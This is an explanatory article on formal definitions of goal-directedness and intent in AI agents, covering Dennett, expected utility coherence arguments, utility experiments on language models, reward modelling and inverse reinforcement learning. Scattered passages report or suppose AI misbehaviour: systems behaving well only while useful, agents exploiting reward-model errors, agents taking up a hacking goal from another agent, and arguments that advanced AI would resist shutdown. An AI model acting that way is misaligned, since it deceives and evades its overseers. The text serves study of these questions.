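# Formal definitions of intent and goal-directedness in AI agents

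## Goals, intentions and what a formal definition must do

Formal definitions of goal-directedness and intent are attempts to state mathematically when an AI system pursues a goal, how strongly it does so, and which outcomes it acts to bring about. People use the everyday words loosely, ascribing goals to colleagues, dogs, chess programs and, less seriously, thermostats, and they mostly manage without a theory. Interest in stricter definitions has grown with AI agents, which are programs that browse the web, write and run code, and carry out long tasks with little supervision. Philosophy, economics and reinforcement learning (the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from numerical scores) have each supplied part of the vocabulary, but this work has not yet produced an agreed method, as Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation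 of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*.

### Three questions

Suppose a mouse runs down a corridor, eats a piece of cheese and leaves footprints in the sawdust. An observer may wonder whether the mouse had a goal or was merely running about. If it was after the cheese, the observer may also wonder how strongly it pursued that goal. A mouse that turns the right way nine times in ten seems more set on cheese than one that does so six times in ten. A third question is which outcomes the mouse intended, meaning those it acted in order to bring about. If it ran to get the cheese, it intended to eat the cheese but not to leave footprints, although it caused both.

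Writers often confuse these questions, although answering one does not answer the others. A high score for cheese-seeking does not show whether the mouse meant to leave footprints. Many people would say that a thermostat has a goal in some thin sense but would hesitate to say that it intends anything. Philosophers also treat wanting and intending as different states, and *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) lists them separately. Which goal a system has is another question, and inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods for inferring goals from behaviour, tries to answer it. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes that question from its own, which is how far a system is optimising a goal.

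Identifying a system's goal is useful in practice because, as Levine (2026) writes in *Math for AI Safety*, "the same drone can deliver a pizza or a bomb, depending on its goal." The operator's purpose does not always determine that goal. Levine cites the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which hundreds of AI agents acquired their goal, hacking the site, from another AI agent rather than from a human. Knowing what a system represents is not enough to identify its goal either. Chalmers points out that a system may represent a war because it believes one has broken out or because it is trying to start one.

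Loose usage also causes problems. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) criticises research on AI scheming, meaning covert action by AI systems against the people overseeing them, for describing results in terms of beliefs and goals that the findings often do not support. In law, much depends on whether a person meant to do something or it merely happened. *Can AI systems have free will?* (List, 2025) contrasts a premeditated crime with a harm done by a sleepwalker. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) summarises work by Chiappetta and Mahari, who draw on American case law for a test of "functional intentionality" in AI systems, with levels meant to serve as thresholds for managing risk.

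### The intentional stance

Much of the formal work goes back to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, whose *True Believers* (1981) describes three strategies for predicting what a thing will do. The physical stance uses the thing's material make-up and the laws of physics, as when a cook predicts what will happen to a pot left on the burner. The design stance assumes that the thing will do what it was designed to do, so anybody can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. The intentional stance treats the thing as a rational agent. One works out which beliefs and desires it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose, and predicts that it will act to further those desires in light of those beliefs. For example, a mouse that can see cheese on its left ought to believe that the cheese is there, and mice ought to want food, so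 one predicts that the mouse will go left.

Dennett holds that having beliefs and desires is nothing more than being a system whose behaviour the intentional stance predicts reliably and extensively. His *Precis of the intentional stance* (1988) adds that this is true of a system "whatever its innards".

The thesis seems to imply that everything has beliefs and desires, an objection Dennett raises himself with the example of the lectern in his lecture room. If we assume the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, we correctly predict that it will stay put. Dennett rules the lectern out because this gives no predictive power that the audience lacked beforehand. They already knew it would do nothing and made up beliefs and desires to fit. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) states this reply as a general condition, that talk of beliefs and desires has to explain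 the system better than treating it as a physical object or an artifact does. Ascribing goals then means comparing explanations, and several of the mathematical proposals make such a comparison.

A second worry is that goals then depend on who is looking. An engineer who understands a thermostat has no need to credit it with desires. Dennett imagines Martian physicists who understand human beings in the same way and can forecast the stock market particle by particle. He argues that they would still miss something real. A broker can order 500 shares with countless different finger movements and vocal cord vibrations, all with the same effect on the market, and only a description in terms of what the broker wants identifies what these have in common. Observers can choose whether to adopt the stance, but whether it succeeds is an objective fact. List goes further. He treats the stance's success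 as evidence that a system really is an agent, not as what makes it one, much as the success of explanations by gravity is evidence that gravity exists.

A good record of predicting a system's behavior covers only the circumstances in which someone has observed it. Because the record doesn't explain why the predictions came true, it gives little reason to expect them to hold in very different circumstances, which is a problem for anyone concerned with future systems.

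### Goals as internal states

On the rival view, goals are something inside the system. The philosophical debate is mostly about belief. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006), most contemporary philosophers of mind accept most of representationalism, the view that believing something typically involves having a representation of it in one's head that helps cause behaviour. Jerry Fodor took these representations to be sentences in an inner language of thought, while Fred Dretske took them to be internal states whose function is to track features of the surroundings. Applied to goals, the view would be that a mouse wants cheese if some state inside it represents getting cheese and steers the mouse accordingly.

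The Encyclopedia illustrates the difference with an alien, "Rudolfo", who steps out of a spacecraft and becomes a tax lawyer and football fan. Nobody knows what is in his head. Philosophers who treat the pattern of actual and possible behaviour as fundamental will say that he believes a field goal is worth three points. A strict representationalist can't say so without knowing what is in his head. Dennett did not deny that there are inner representations, and he thought some version of the language-of-thought hypothesis would probably prove correct. But he held that the existence of a pattern in behaviour and the existence of a matching pattern in the brain are separate empirical claims, and that the second could be false even if the first was true.

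For AI systems, the dispute is partly about evidence. Chalmers distinguishes behavioural interpretation, based on a system's inputs and outputs, from mechanistic interpretation, based on its internal processes. He finds the same split in the philosophy of the 1970s. Donald Davidson wanted to recover a person's beliefs and desires from behaviour alone, while David Lewis allowed all the physical facts as evidence.

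Arghal and colleagues give two reasons for thinking that behaviour is insufficient evidence of a system's goals. An observer may conclude that a system lacks a goal when it only lacks the ability to achieve it. A system with goals its makers would not want may also behave well because doing so is useful to it for the time being. A defender of the behavioural view can reply that a wider range of trials would expose both cases, because the incapable system would succeed at easier tasks and the other would change its behaviour once behaving well stopped being useful. That reply is fair in principle, but nobody can run all the trials. Examining internal states is also difficult, because someone must decide which of them count as goals, and on Dennett's account only their role in regulating behaviour could make them representations of anything.

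On either view, language models are harder to interpret than animals. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) observes that feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating are safe guesses about what most animals want. Given these goals, one can infer an animal's beliefs from its actions. No such list exists for language models, so several attributions of beliefs and goals might predict a language model's behavior equally well, and there may be no fact about which is correct. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and that a score only indicates how well a formal model fits the system it models.

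### The formal tools and the mouse

Nearly all the proposals use the same few mathematical objects, which one example from MacDermott and colleagues is enough to introduce. A mouse stands in the middle of a grid, and a piece of cheese lies to the left or right with equal probability. The mouse observes which side the cheese is on, then moves towards it with probability 0.8 and away from it with probability 0.2.

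That last sentence states the mouse's *policy*, a rule that gives, for each thing a system may observe, the probability of each action. A *utility function* assigns a number to each outcome, higher for outcomes the system is taken to prefer. Here cheese has utility +1 and no cheese −1. The *expected utility* of a policy is the average utility of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. For this mouse it is

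0.8 × (+1) + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6.

A mouse that ignores the cheese and flips a coin has expected utility 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. A mouse that always goes to the cheese has expected utility 1, and one that always runs the wrong way has −1.

Most tasks take more than one step, and researchers model them with a *Markov decision process*, in which the next state depends only on the present state and action. Arghal and colleagues built one for a language model moving through a maze. The state is the square the model occupies, and the actions are up, down, left and right. A transition rule moves the model to the next square, or leaves it in place if a wall blocks the way. The process also includes a *reward*, a number the system receives at each step, and a discount factor, which sets how much later rewards count. Reward and utility need separate names because what a trained system pursues may differ from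 the reward it had in training. If the system cannot see the full state, the process is *partially observable*, as it is for a mouse that can smell the direction of the cheese but doesn't know its own position.

A *causal influence diagram* is a graph of causes and effects whose nodes are marked as decisions, chance events or utilities. The mouse's diagram has four nodes. S is the side on which the cheese lies, D is the direction the mouse takes, T is whether it gets the cheese, and U is the resulting utility. An arrow runs from S to D, because the mouse sees the cheese before it moves. Arrows run from both S and D to T, because getting the cheese depends on where it is and where the mouse goes, and a last arrow runs from T to U. By convention D is a rectangle and U a diamond. The probability of any combination of events is a product with one factor for each node. Leaving out U, which T fixes,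 this gives

P(S, D, T) = P(S) × P(D | S) × P(T | S, D),

where the bar means "given". The middle factor is the mouse's policy.

An *intervention* is a change made from outside to a variable, or to how it responds to its causes, to see what else changes. It replaces one factor in the formula and leaves the others alone. In Levine's example, seeing smoke raises the probability of fire, but switching on a smoke machine does not. Similarly, if we see the mouse go left, we can infer that the cheese is probably on the left and that the mouse gets it with probability 0.8. If we instead pick the mouse up and put it down on the left, we cut the arrow from S to D. The cheese is then equally likely to be on either side, so the probability that the mouse gets it falls to 0.5.

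Interventions can also test for a goal. Levine supposes that someone wires a thermostat's output to an air conditioner instead of a heater. As the room cools, the thermostat keeps the air conditioner running, and the room gets colder still. The thermostat had kept the room warm only as long as the mechanisms around it stayed the same.

### What researchers ask of a definition

Expected utility alone does not work as a measure of goal-directedness. Suppose we change the mouse's utilities to 10 for cheese and 0 for no cheese. Its expected utility rises from 0.6 to 8, even though its behavior stays the same. The zero point and unit of a utility function are usually arbitrary, as they are on a temperature scale, so MacDermott and colleagues require that shifting or rescaling the utilities leave the score unchanged.

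They also want a measure to distinguish accidental results from intended ones. The coin-flipping mouse gets the cheese half the time without seeking it, so it should score zero. A mouse whose movements have no effect on whether it gets the cheese should also score zero, however often it gets it. A policy that always takes the one best action should score highest. A mouse that *avoids* the cheese 80% of the time is harder to score, because its bad results are no accident either. Anyone proposing a measure has to decide whether that mouse's score should be high, low or below zero.

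A definition that gives everything a goal would be useless, and the lectern example shows how easy it is to end up with one. Definitions based on utility are especially at risk, because any behaviour maximises some utility function if the function can be chosen freely. The usual remedies are to restrict the permitted goals, for instance to simple ones, or to require that the goal explain the behaviour better than some alternative explanation does.

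The definition should also be testable. An investigator should be able to compute the answer from obtainable data and find evidence in the data against a proposed goal. Rajcic and Søgaard show that this is hard even with mice. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece of cheese, any cheese, or relief from hunger, and its behaviour in one maze fits all three. If a second mouse is added and each animal's best move depends on the other's, the amount of computation can grow exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

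AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people want them to. Researchers in this field also expect a goal-directed system to adapt when its environment changes, so that knowing its goal helps predict what it will do in a new environment. Many expect it to weigh distant consequences too. This requirement is largely specific to alignment, where researchers fear systems that plan far ahead; in neuroscience, a short-sighted animal can still be goal-directed. Alignment researchers disagree about how to choose a definition. Some treat these intuitions as data that a definition should mostly fit. Others prefer to ask which definition, if any, makes the arguments about AI risk sound, and accept that those arguments fail if none does.

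The hardest part of defining goal-directedness is separating it from competence. A poor chess player may want to win as much as a grandmaster, so a definition should require only a little ability. Yet a system that pursues a goal more strongly should, other things equal, reach it more efficiently, and an observer sees only the results. If a mouse in a maze goes the wrong way one time in five, the cause could be clumsiness or a weak appetite. The observer would have to change the maze or look inside the mouse to find out which.

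## Expected utility maximisation as a definition of having a goal

Economists and game theorists have long defined a system as having a goal if it makes choices that maximise expected utility. The definition rests on a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s, which gives the conditions under which a single utility function can represent all of an agent's preferences between uncertain prospects.

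### The theorem

The prospects are *lotteries*, meaning probability distributions over outcomes. One lottery might give a mouse cheese with probability 0.8 and nothing with probability 0.2. A certain outcome is a lottery with only one prize. The theorem has four axioms:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent likes one at least as much as the other. It may be indifferent, but it can always compare them.
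- Transitivity: if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then it likes X at least as much as Z.
- Continuity: if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then a gamble between X and Z is better than Y when X is likely enough, and worse than Y when Z is likely enough.
- Independence: if it prefers X to Y, it also prefers a gamble between X and Z to a gamble between Y and Z at the same odds.

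An agent whose preferences satisfy all four behaves as if it gave each outcome a number and always chose the lottery with the highest average. In symbols, there is a function u such that the agent likes lottery L at least as much as lottery M exactly when

Σ L(ω) u(ω) ≥ Σ M(ω) u(ω),

where ω runs over the outcomes and L(ω) is the probability of ω under L. The converse holds too, so an agent that violates any of the axioms has no such function. The agent need not do any arithmetic, because u is only a compact record of what it would choose.

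Suppose a mouse prefers cheese to a crumb and a crumb to nothing. We can set the utility of cheese at 1 and of nothing at 0. To find the utility of the crumb, we offer the mouse a choice between the crumb for certain and a gamble that yields cheese with probability p and nothing otherwise, and we vary p. If the mouse is indifferent when p is 0.3, the crumb has utility 0.3. On a scale from −1 for nothing to +1 for cheese, the crumb has utility −0.4, and the mouse's choices are the same. Levine states that the utility function u is unique up to replacing it by au + b, where a is positive. Only the ratios between differences in utility are fixed. On both scales, the difference between crumb and cheese is 7/3 of the difference between nothing and crumb. Expected utility alone therefore cannot measure how strongly a mouse pursues cheese.

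The usual reason given for expecting an AI system to satisfy the axioms is that violating them leaves an agent worse off. The standard illustration is the *money pump*, in which an agent prefers tea to coffee, cocoa to tea and coffee to cocoa, and will pay 10 cents to swap any drink for one it prefers. It starts with a coffee and a dollar. After swapping for tea, then cocoa, then coffee, it has coffee again but only 70 cents. After ten swaps it has tea and no money, though it could have had tea and 90 cents by stopping after the first swap. Levine suggests that competition may eliminate agents that lose in this way, leaving agents that look like maximisers whether or not anyone designed them to be.

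### Any behaviour maximises some utility function

The theorem does not specify what counts as an outcome. The axioms allow an agent to have preferences over whole histories, meaning complete sequences of its observations and actions, and this makes the definition useless as a test of goals. For any deterministic policy, we can define a utility function that assigns 1 to every history in which the system follows that policy throughout and 0 to every other history. Following the policy guarantees a utility of 1, the maximum possible, so the policy maximises expected utility.

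For example, a mouse might run left whatever it sees. The cheese may be on either side and the mouse may go either way, so there are four possible histories. If the two in which the mouse goes left have utility 1 and the other two have utility 0, the mouse maximises expected utility while ignoring the cheese.

The same freedom in choosing what utility depends on also undermines the money pump argument. Katja Grace's *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021) describes a traveller who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. The airline has not exploited the traveller, who wanted a trip. The agent swapping drinks may likewise enjoy the swaps. We can call it inconsistent only if we assume that it cares only about the drink and the money it ends up with. Some behaviour does fail the test if utility may depend only on such end results, but the observer has to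 add that restriction because it is not part of the theorem.

### A maximiser never takes the wrong turn

With that restriction in place, the definition fails in the opposite way. Suppose only the cheese matters, again with utility +1 for getting it and −1 for missing it. A mouse that goes towards the cheese with probability q has expected utility 2q − 1, which is highest when q is 1, so a mouse that values cheese and can see where it is would always go towards it. Our mouse has q = 0.8, so it is not maximising this function. If it preferred to miss the cheese, q would be 0. If it were indifferent to cheese, every value of q would be optimal. So a mouse that gets the cheese four times in five either wants nothing or is not an expected utility maximiser. The same is true of a mouse that gets it 51% or 99% of the time.

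Utilities over histories don't help here. Under the 0.8 policy, every combination of cheese position and direction sometimes occurs, so the recipe gives all four histories utility 1 and every policy has the same expected utility.

Psychologists and economists handle erratic choosers by adding noise. In a model that goes back to L. L. Thurstone in 1927, each option has an average utility μ, the chooser's valuation varies randomly around it with variance σ², and the chooser picks whichever option looks better at that moment. The probability of choosing x over y is

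P(x over y) = Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For the 0.8 mouse the quantity in brackets is about 0.84, and for a mouse that goes the right way 99% of the time it is about 2.33. This is a degree of a sort. But it is a ratio of utility to noise, so it still cannot tell clumsiness from a weak appetite.

### The dispute over coherence arguments

In AI safety, the theorem became part of an argument that advanced AI will be dangerous. The philosopher Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT, reconstructs the argument in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023). Its first premise is that an agent that cannot be represented as maximising expected utility is liable to pursue a *dominated* strategy, one that leaves it worse off in some respect it cares about and better off in none. On this argument, sufficiently advanced AI systems will avoid such strategies,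 so they will be expected utility maximisers. Proponents typically add that these systems will seem goal-directed, acquire power and resources, and resist attempts to shut them down.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected to that last addition. If any behaviour maximises some utility function, even that of a robot that just twitches, then learning that a system is a maximiser gives no reason to think it has goals in the ordinary sense. Shah did not conclude that AI systems will lack goals. People may well build systems that have them, but that prediction is about people and does not follow from the theorem. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts Shah's argument as technically sound but holds that it misses an important connection. On this view, the test is whether maximisation is the best explanation of what the system does. Maximisation explains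 the twitching robot no more simply than a list of its twitches would, because the utility function would have to list every twitch too.

Grace defends a weaker link between coherence and goals. She argues that coherence can matter without ruling out any behaviour, because it can still make some behaviour more likely. She also points out that an observer may be able to explain a system's behaviour as consistent even when the system's own preferences are not. In her example, an assistant program offers to buy its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then takes a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 for no more than $5 would have bought. An observer can always suppose that the program wanted exactly this sequence of deals. But if it actually wants its user to have gym access and money, and weighs these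 differently from one comparison to the next, it is wasting a dollar a week by its own standards and has a reason to change.

Grace expects such changes to be small. A creature that is unsure whether a red ball is worth ten blue balls or fifteen is more likely to settle on twelve than to develop a wish to ride a dolphin. Becoming more coherent will also make it waste less, and so pursue what it already wanted more forcefully. Designers and competitors may also push it towards coherence. Grace concedes that nobody knows how strong this pressure is, and that hundreds of thousands of years have not made humans coherent. She adds that the pressure may not apply to a system with no preferences beyond a tendency to behave in certain ways. This limits how far her reply can support a definition, because the pressure exists only if preferences are something inside the system, and in that case behaviour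 that fits a utility function is not enough to show that the system has goals.

Thornley attacks a premise that Shah and Grace do not challenge. He examined the theorems that people cite and found none that connects a failure to maximise expected utility with dominated strategies. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem does not concern dominated strategies, and neither does Leonard Savage's later version, which also derives an agent's probabilities from its preferences. *Dutch book* arguments show that an agent whose degrees of belief violate the laws of probability will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money, but they constrain only beliefs, not preferences. The complete class theorem does concern dominated strategies, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

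The remaining arguments for the axioms are money pumps, which depend on assumptions about how the agent will respond to a series of offers. Johan Gustafsson's 2022 book gives one for each axiom, but those for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume completeness, so they don't support these axioms if completeness fails.

Completeness is a stronger assumption than it seems. Thornley imagines someone who cannot choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. If they were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them prefer it to the album. Often it would not, and then they have a *preferential gap*, which completeness rules out. Someone could try to exploit this gap by getting the owner of the egg and a dollar to swap both for the album, and then to swap the album for the egg alone. Neither swap goes against the owner's preferences, but together they lose the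 owner a dollar. Thornley proposes that an agent should never choose an option that it likes less than one it has already turned down. Under this rule, the owner who has given up the egg and the dollar refuses to swap the album for the egg alone. Thornley shows that an agent can follow the rule without ever acting against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive and it knows in advance which trades are coming. Such an agent avoids every money pump for completeness without being an expected utility maximiser.

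Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a coherence theorem. Levine applies the term to von Neumann and Morgenstern's result because it derives maximisation from axioms about preferences, and in that sense coherence theorems plainly exist. An Effective Altruism Forum reply to *There are no coherence theorems* calls the title straightforwardly wrong and adds that a critic would need a more compelling case against completeness and against other possible Dutch book arguments. But completeness is a premise of the argument about advanced AI, so the people making that argument need to give a reason to believe it. Thornley's rule creates a problem for anyone who can only observe behaviour. In the example, the owner acts just like someone who prefers the album to the egg with a dollar, and the egg with a dollar to the egg alone. An observer would need to see other series of offers to discover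 the gap in the owner's preferences.

### Utility functions fitted to language models

Whether existing AI systems have coherent preferences is an empirical question, and language models are convenient to test because researchers can ask them thousands of questions. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They showed 18 open-source and 5 proprietary models two outcomes at a time and asked which they would prefer, allowing them to answer only "A" or "B". In most experiments they asked each question ten times, and they also swapped the order of the options. They then fitted Thurstone's model to the answers.

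If a model answered at random, a quarter of all triples of outcomes would form a cycle like the one with the drinks. In the largest models, fewer than 1% did. The fitted utilities also predicted larger models' choices more accurately than smaller models' choices. To test the expected utility formula, the researchers asked about gambles such as an even chance of $100 or nothing. In larger models, the utility of a gamble was closer to the average utility of its prizes, even when the model had to estimate the probabilities itself, as with an upcoming election.

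Two further experiments bear more directly on goals. In 20 small scenarios, each of two starting states led to a good or a bad ending with different probabilities. The larger the model, the more closely its valuation of a starting state matched how likely that state was to end well. This pattern disappeared when the probabilities were unrealistic, for instance when hard work reduced the chance of a promotion. In the other experiment, models answered open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, and the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

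Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in language models "in a meaningful sense". Their experiments are good evidence that large models have fairly consistent opinions about which outcomes are better, but much weaker evidence that the models pursue those outcomes, since no experiment gave a model a way to bring one about. A critic can rank 500 films without trying to get any of them made. The forced-choice format also hides preferential gaps, because a model that must reply "A" or "B" cannot decline to compare.

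### How stable the choices are

Mazeika and colleagues found that the utilities of GPT-4o and its smaller version remained highly correlated when they translated the questions, reworded them, relabelled the options or placed them after long stretches of software engineering text. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, found much less stability when they tested five models, including GPT-4o, on 180 questions from international opinion surveys. Reversing the order of the answers, or asking for a number instead of words, often moved a model's responses by more than the standard deviation between countries. They also report that the main findings of *Utility Engineering* did not replicate once the answer options included indifference.

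These results are less contradictory than they seem, because a list that runs from an asteroid strike to a free kayak contains many easy comparisons. The overall correlation can stay high even when close calls flip. Buchanan and Foster (2026) found something similar in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, where they asked twelve models to choose between investment portfolios described by expected return and level of risk. The models' rankings were almost always transitive, and the models reliably chose a higher return at the same risk. But changing an option's position in the list could change how strongly a model favoured it, and so could adding a third portfolio that no sensible investor would choose. This is a problem for using choice probabilities to measure the strength of a goal, even though the rankings were fairly stable.

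Noise of the kind Thurstone described would be harmless, since it leaves a single ranking underneath. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) tested whether language models have such a ranking by asking seven open-weight models to judge jokes, moral dilemmas about a runaway car, the populations of American cities and the half-lives of isotopes. If a model's choices come from one ranking plus the same kind of noise for every item, then whenever x usually beats y and y usually beats z, x should beat z at least as often as either of those happens. The models broke this rule more often than chance allows, even when the researchers held the wording and the order of options fixed. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete. Thurstone's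 model with a separate variance for each item, which Mazeika and colleagues used, can accommodate some violations of the rule, but not a cycle like this one.

Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model may switch between several rankings, each consistent in itself. Suppose a model ranks three options ABC, BCA or CAB, each a third of the time. It then prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, each two times in three. Such mixtures often predicted new choices better than a single ranking did. The effective number of rankings on the moral dilemmas ranged from one, for Google's Gemma 4 31B, to nearly five, for DeepSeek-R1 14B, though in simulations the method became less reliable at five. If the mixtures reflect competing values, some models may have no single goal. But one model also needed nearly five rankings for city populations, which have little to do with values, so gaps in knowledge could explain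 some of the pattern.

*Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) tested whether models' preferences extend sensibly to new cases. It took outcomes from *Utility Engineering* and built 100 "ladders", each with seven versions of an outcome running from least to most desirable. Models then compared every version with 30 unrelated outcomes. A model that prefers A to B, and prefers an improved A to the original, should not prefer B to the improved A, so it should choose better versions at least as often as worse ones. Across 16 model configurations, only 59.5% of the seven-step sequences had no reversals. The best configuration, Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning, reached 80.1%. When the models compared versions on the same ladder directly, they agreed with the intended order 97.3% of the time, so they could tell which version was better.

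The test is strict, since a sequence fails if it has even one small dip, and most sequences showed a clear trend. But the results are still evidence against the claim that coherence increases with scale. With reasoning off, OpenAI's mid-sized GPT-5.4 Mini scored 54.1%, while the larger standard model scored 41.3%. Reasoning raised the smallest model in the family from 25.3% to 58.2%, above the standard model's score without reasoning. A utility function fitted to a language model's answers therefore describes how the model answers when asked in a particular way, and it may fit less well for outcomes that were not on the original list.

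### From an ideal to a measure

Later measures of goal-directedness keep expected utility theory's model of ideal behaviour. The theory identifies the best possible policy for a given utility function and description of the situation, and researchers can then ask how close a real policy comes to it. To get a useful answer, they have to limit which goals are permitted. Maximum entropy goal-directedness, for instance, scores a system against a stated utility function or family of functions. Researchers also need to measure the degree to which a system pursues a goal.

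The last condition to add is that the agent's behaviour must causally influence the outcome. If a keeper gives the mouse cheese whatever it does, every policy is optimal, so by the standard of expected utility theory the mouse is seeking cheese perfectly even when it is asleep.

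## Reward modelling and inverse reinforcement learning

Expected utility theory starts from a utility function, which machine learning researchers can get from data in two ways. In reward modelling, they fit a reward to people's judgements of how a system behaves, then train the system on that reward. In inverse reinforcement learning, they fit a reward to the system's behaviour itself. Both methods use nearly the same formula for noisy choice, applied to a human rater's choices in reward modelling and to the system's own choices in inverse reinforcement learning.

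### Training a reward model

Some tasks are easy to recognise but hard to demonstrate or to score by a written rule. A backflip by a simulated robot is one. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, taught such tasks with a procedure that has four parts:

1. A policy acts in its environment and produces a record of observations and actions.
2. A person watches two clips from the record, each one to two seconds long, and picks the better one. The person may also call them equally good or impossible to compare.
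3. A program adjusts the *reward model*, a neural network that assigns a number to each observation and action, so that it predicts the person's choices as well as possible.
4. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to earn more of this predicted reward.

The parts run side by side, so people keep judging new behaviour as the policy changes.

The third part needs a formula that links rewards to choices. Let R₁ and R₂ be the total predicted rewards of the two clips. Then

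P(clip 1 over clip 2) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)).

This is the *Bradley-Terry model*, published in 1952 as a way to derive scores from pairwise comparisons. The probability of each choice depends only on the gap R₁ − R₂. The person is equally likely to choose either clip when the gap is 0, and chooses the better clip 73% of the time when the gap is 1, 88% when it is 2, and 95% when it is 3. Similarly, the difference between two chess players' ratings gives the probability that one beats the other.

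For each comparison, the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the program gave to the person's actual choice. If the program gave clip 1 a probability of 73%, the loss is 0.31 when the person picks clip 1 and 1.31 when they pick clip 2. Training reduces the total loss. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, because raters make mistakes even when one clip is far better.

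Contractors typically took three to five seconds per comparison and spent between 30 minutes and five hours on each task. They judged less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment.

Developers of language models later adopted this method, with raters comparing two replies to a prompt instead of two clips. In 2025 and 2026 it is one of several used in training. AI models often replace the human raters, and in mathematics and programming, developers can automatically reward a reply if the answer is right or the code passes its tests. Some developers skip the separate reward model and train the policy directly on the comparisons.

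### What the reward model represents

Christiano and colleagues treat the fitted reward as a hidden factor that explains the rater's judgements. Suppose a rater compares clips of a mouse getting the cheese with clips of it missing the cheese, and prefers the successful clip 80% of the time. The fitted difference in reward is ln 4, or about 1.39, because exp(1.39) is about 4 and 4/(4 + 1) is 0.8. That number describes the rater's opinion of the two outcomes, and would be the same even if the mouse hated cheese. The fitted reward is also an incomplete record of the rater's opinion, because Christiano and colleagues left out pairs that the rater called impossible to compare. It therefore doesn't capture the preferential gaps that Thornley describes.

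Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, saw reward modelling as a way to give AI systems their users' intentions. They valued that it separates learning what to achieve, which the reward model does, from learning how to achieve it, which the policy does. If we understand the reward function, they write, "we know what the agent is optimizing for".

That is true of a policy that maximises the reward in every situation, but training does not guarantee such a policy. It adjusts the policy only in the situations that come up, where several goals may lead to the same behaviour. For example, an agent trained on the video game CoinRun learned a different goal from the one its designers rewarded. Leike and colleagues call this difficulty the *reward-result gap* and define it as the difference between the reward model and the reward that perfect inverse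 reinforcement learning would recover from the trained policy. Its causes include rewards that come too rarely and agents that explore too little. On this definition, checking whether a policy pursues its reward requires a way to infer rewards from behaviour.

The reward model may also fail to match what people wanted. Leike and colleagues describe an Atari experiment in which researchers froze a finished reward model and trained a new agent on it. The agent's predicted reward rose while its actual game score fell sharply, because it had learned to exploit errors in the reward model. An observer who knew only the game score would conclude that the agent was failing, when it was very effectively pursuing predicted reward. Fresh human feedback during training reduces the problem, since raters can mark down the exploits they see.

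### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

In reinforcement learning, the reward is given and the task is to find a policy that earns as much of it as possible. Inverse reinforcement learning reverses this task: given a policy, or a record of its actions, the aim is to find a reward that would make the policy a good one. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave three algorithms for this in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). They intended the method for teaching machines skills from examples and for finding out what a natural system is optimising.

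Ng and Russell also described the full set of rewards for which a given policy is optimal. This set always includes a reward of zero everywhere, because every policy is optimal when nothing earns any reward. The definition of an optimal policy does not exclude such solutions, which The Gradient's *Learning from humans* calls "just silly". Ng and Russell therefore preferred a reward under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by a wide margin. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue more broadly that an observer needs some further principle to decide which goals are meaningful, since even a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20° perfectly pursues the goal "set the temperature to 20°". They argue that the choice of principle is arbitrary, and that whether a system has a goal is therefore relative to that choice.

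Sensible rewards are ambiguous too. Adding a constant to a reward or multiplying it by a positive number leaves the best policy unchanged, as with utilities. So does *potential shaping*, which assigns each state s a number Φ(s) and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where γ is the discount factor. Suppose a mouse starts three squares from the cheese, Φ is minus the distance to the cheese, and γ is 1. The mouse earns an extra point for each step towards the cheese and loses one for each step away. Every route to the cheese earns the same three extra points, however much it wanders, so the ranking of the routes stays the same, and an observer can't tell from the mouse's choices whether it enjoys approaching cheese or only eating it.

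Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider reward shaping and rescaling harmless because they never change the optimal policy. Other differences between rewards do change the optimal policy, but perhaps only in states the observer has never seen the system visit. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) lists which changes to a reward leave different kinds of data unaffected, so researchers can check whether the remaining ambiguity matters for their purpose.

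### Maximum causal entropy

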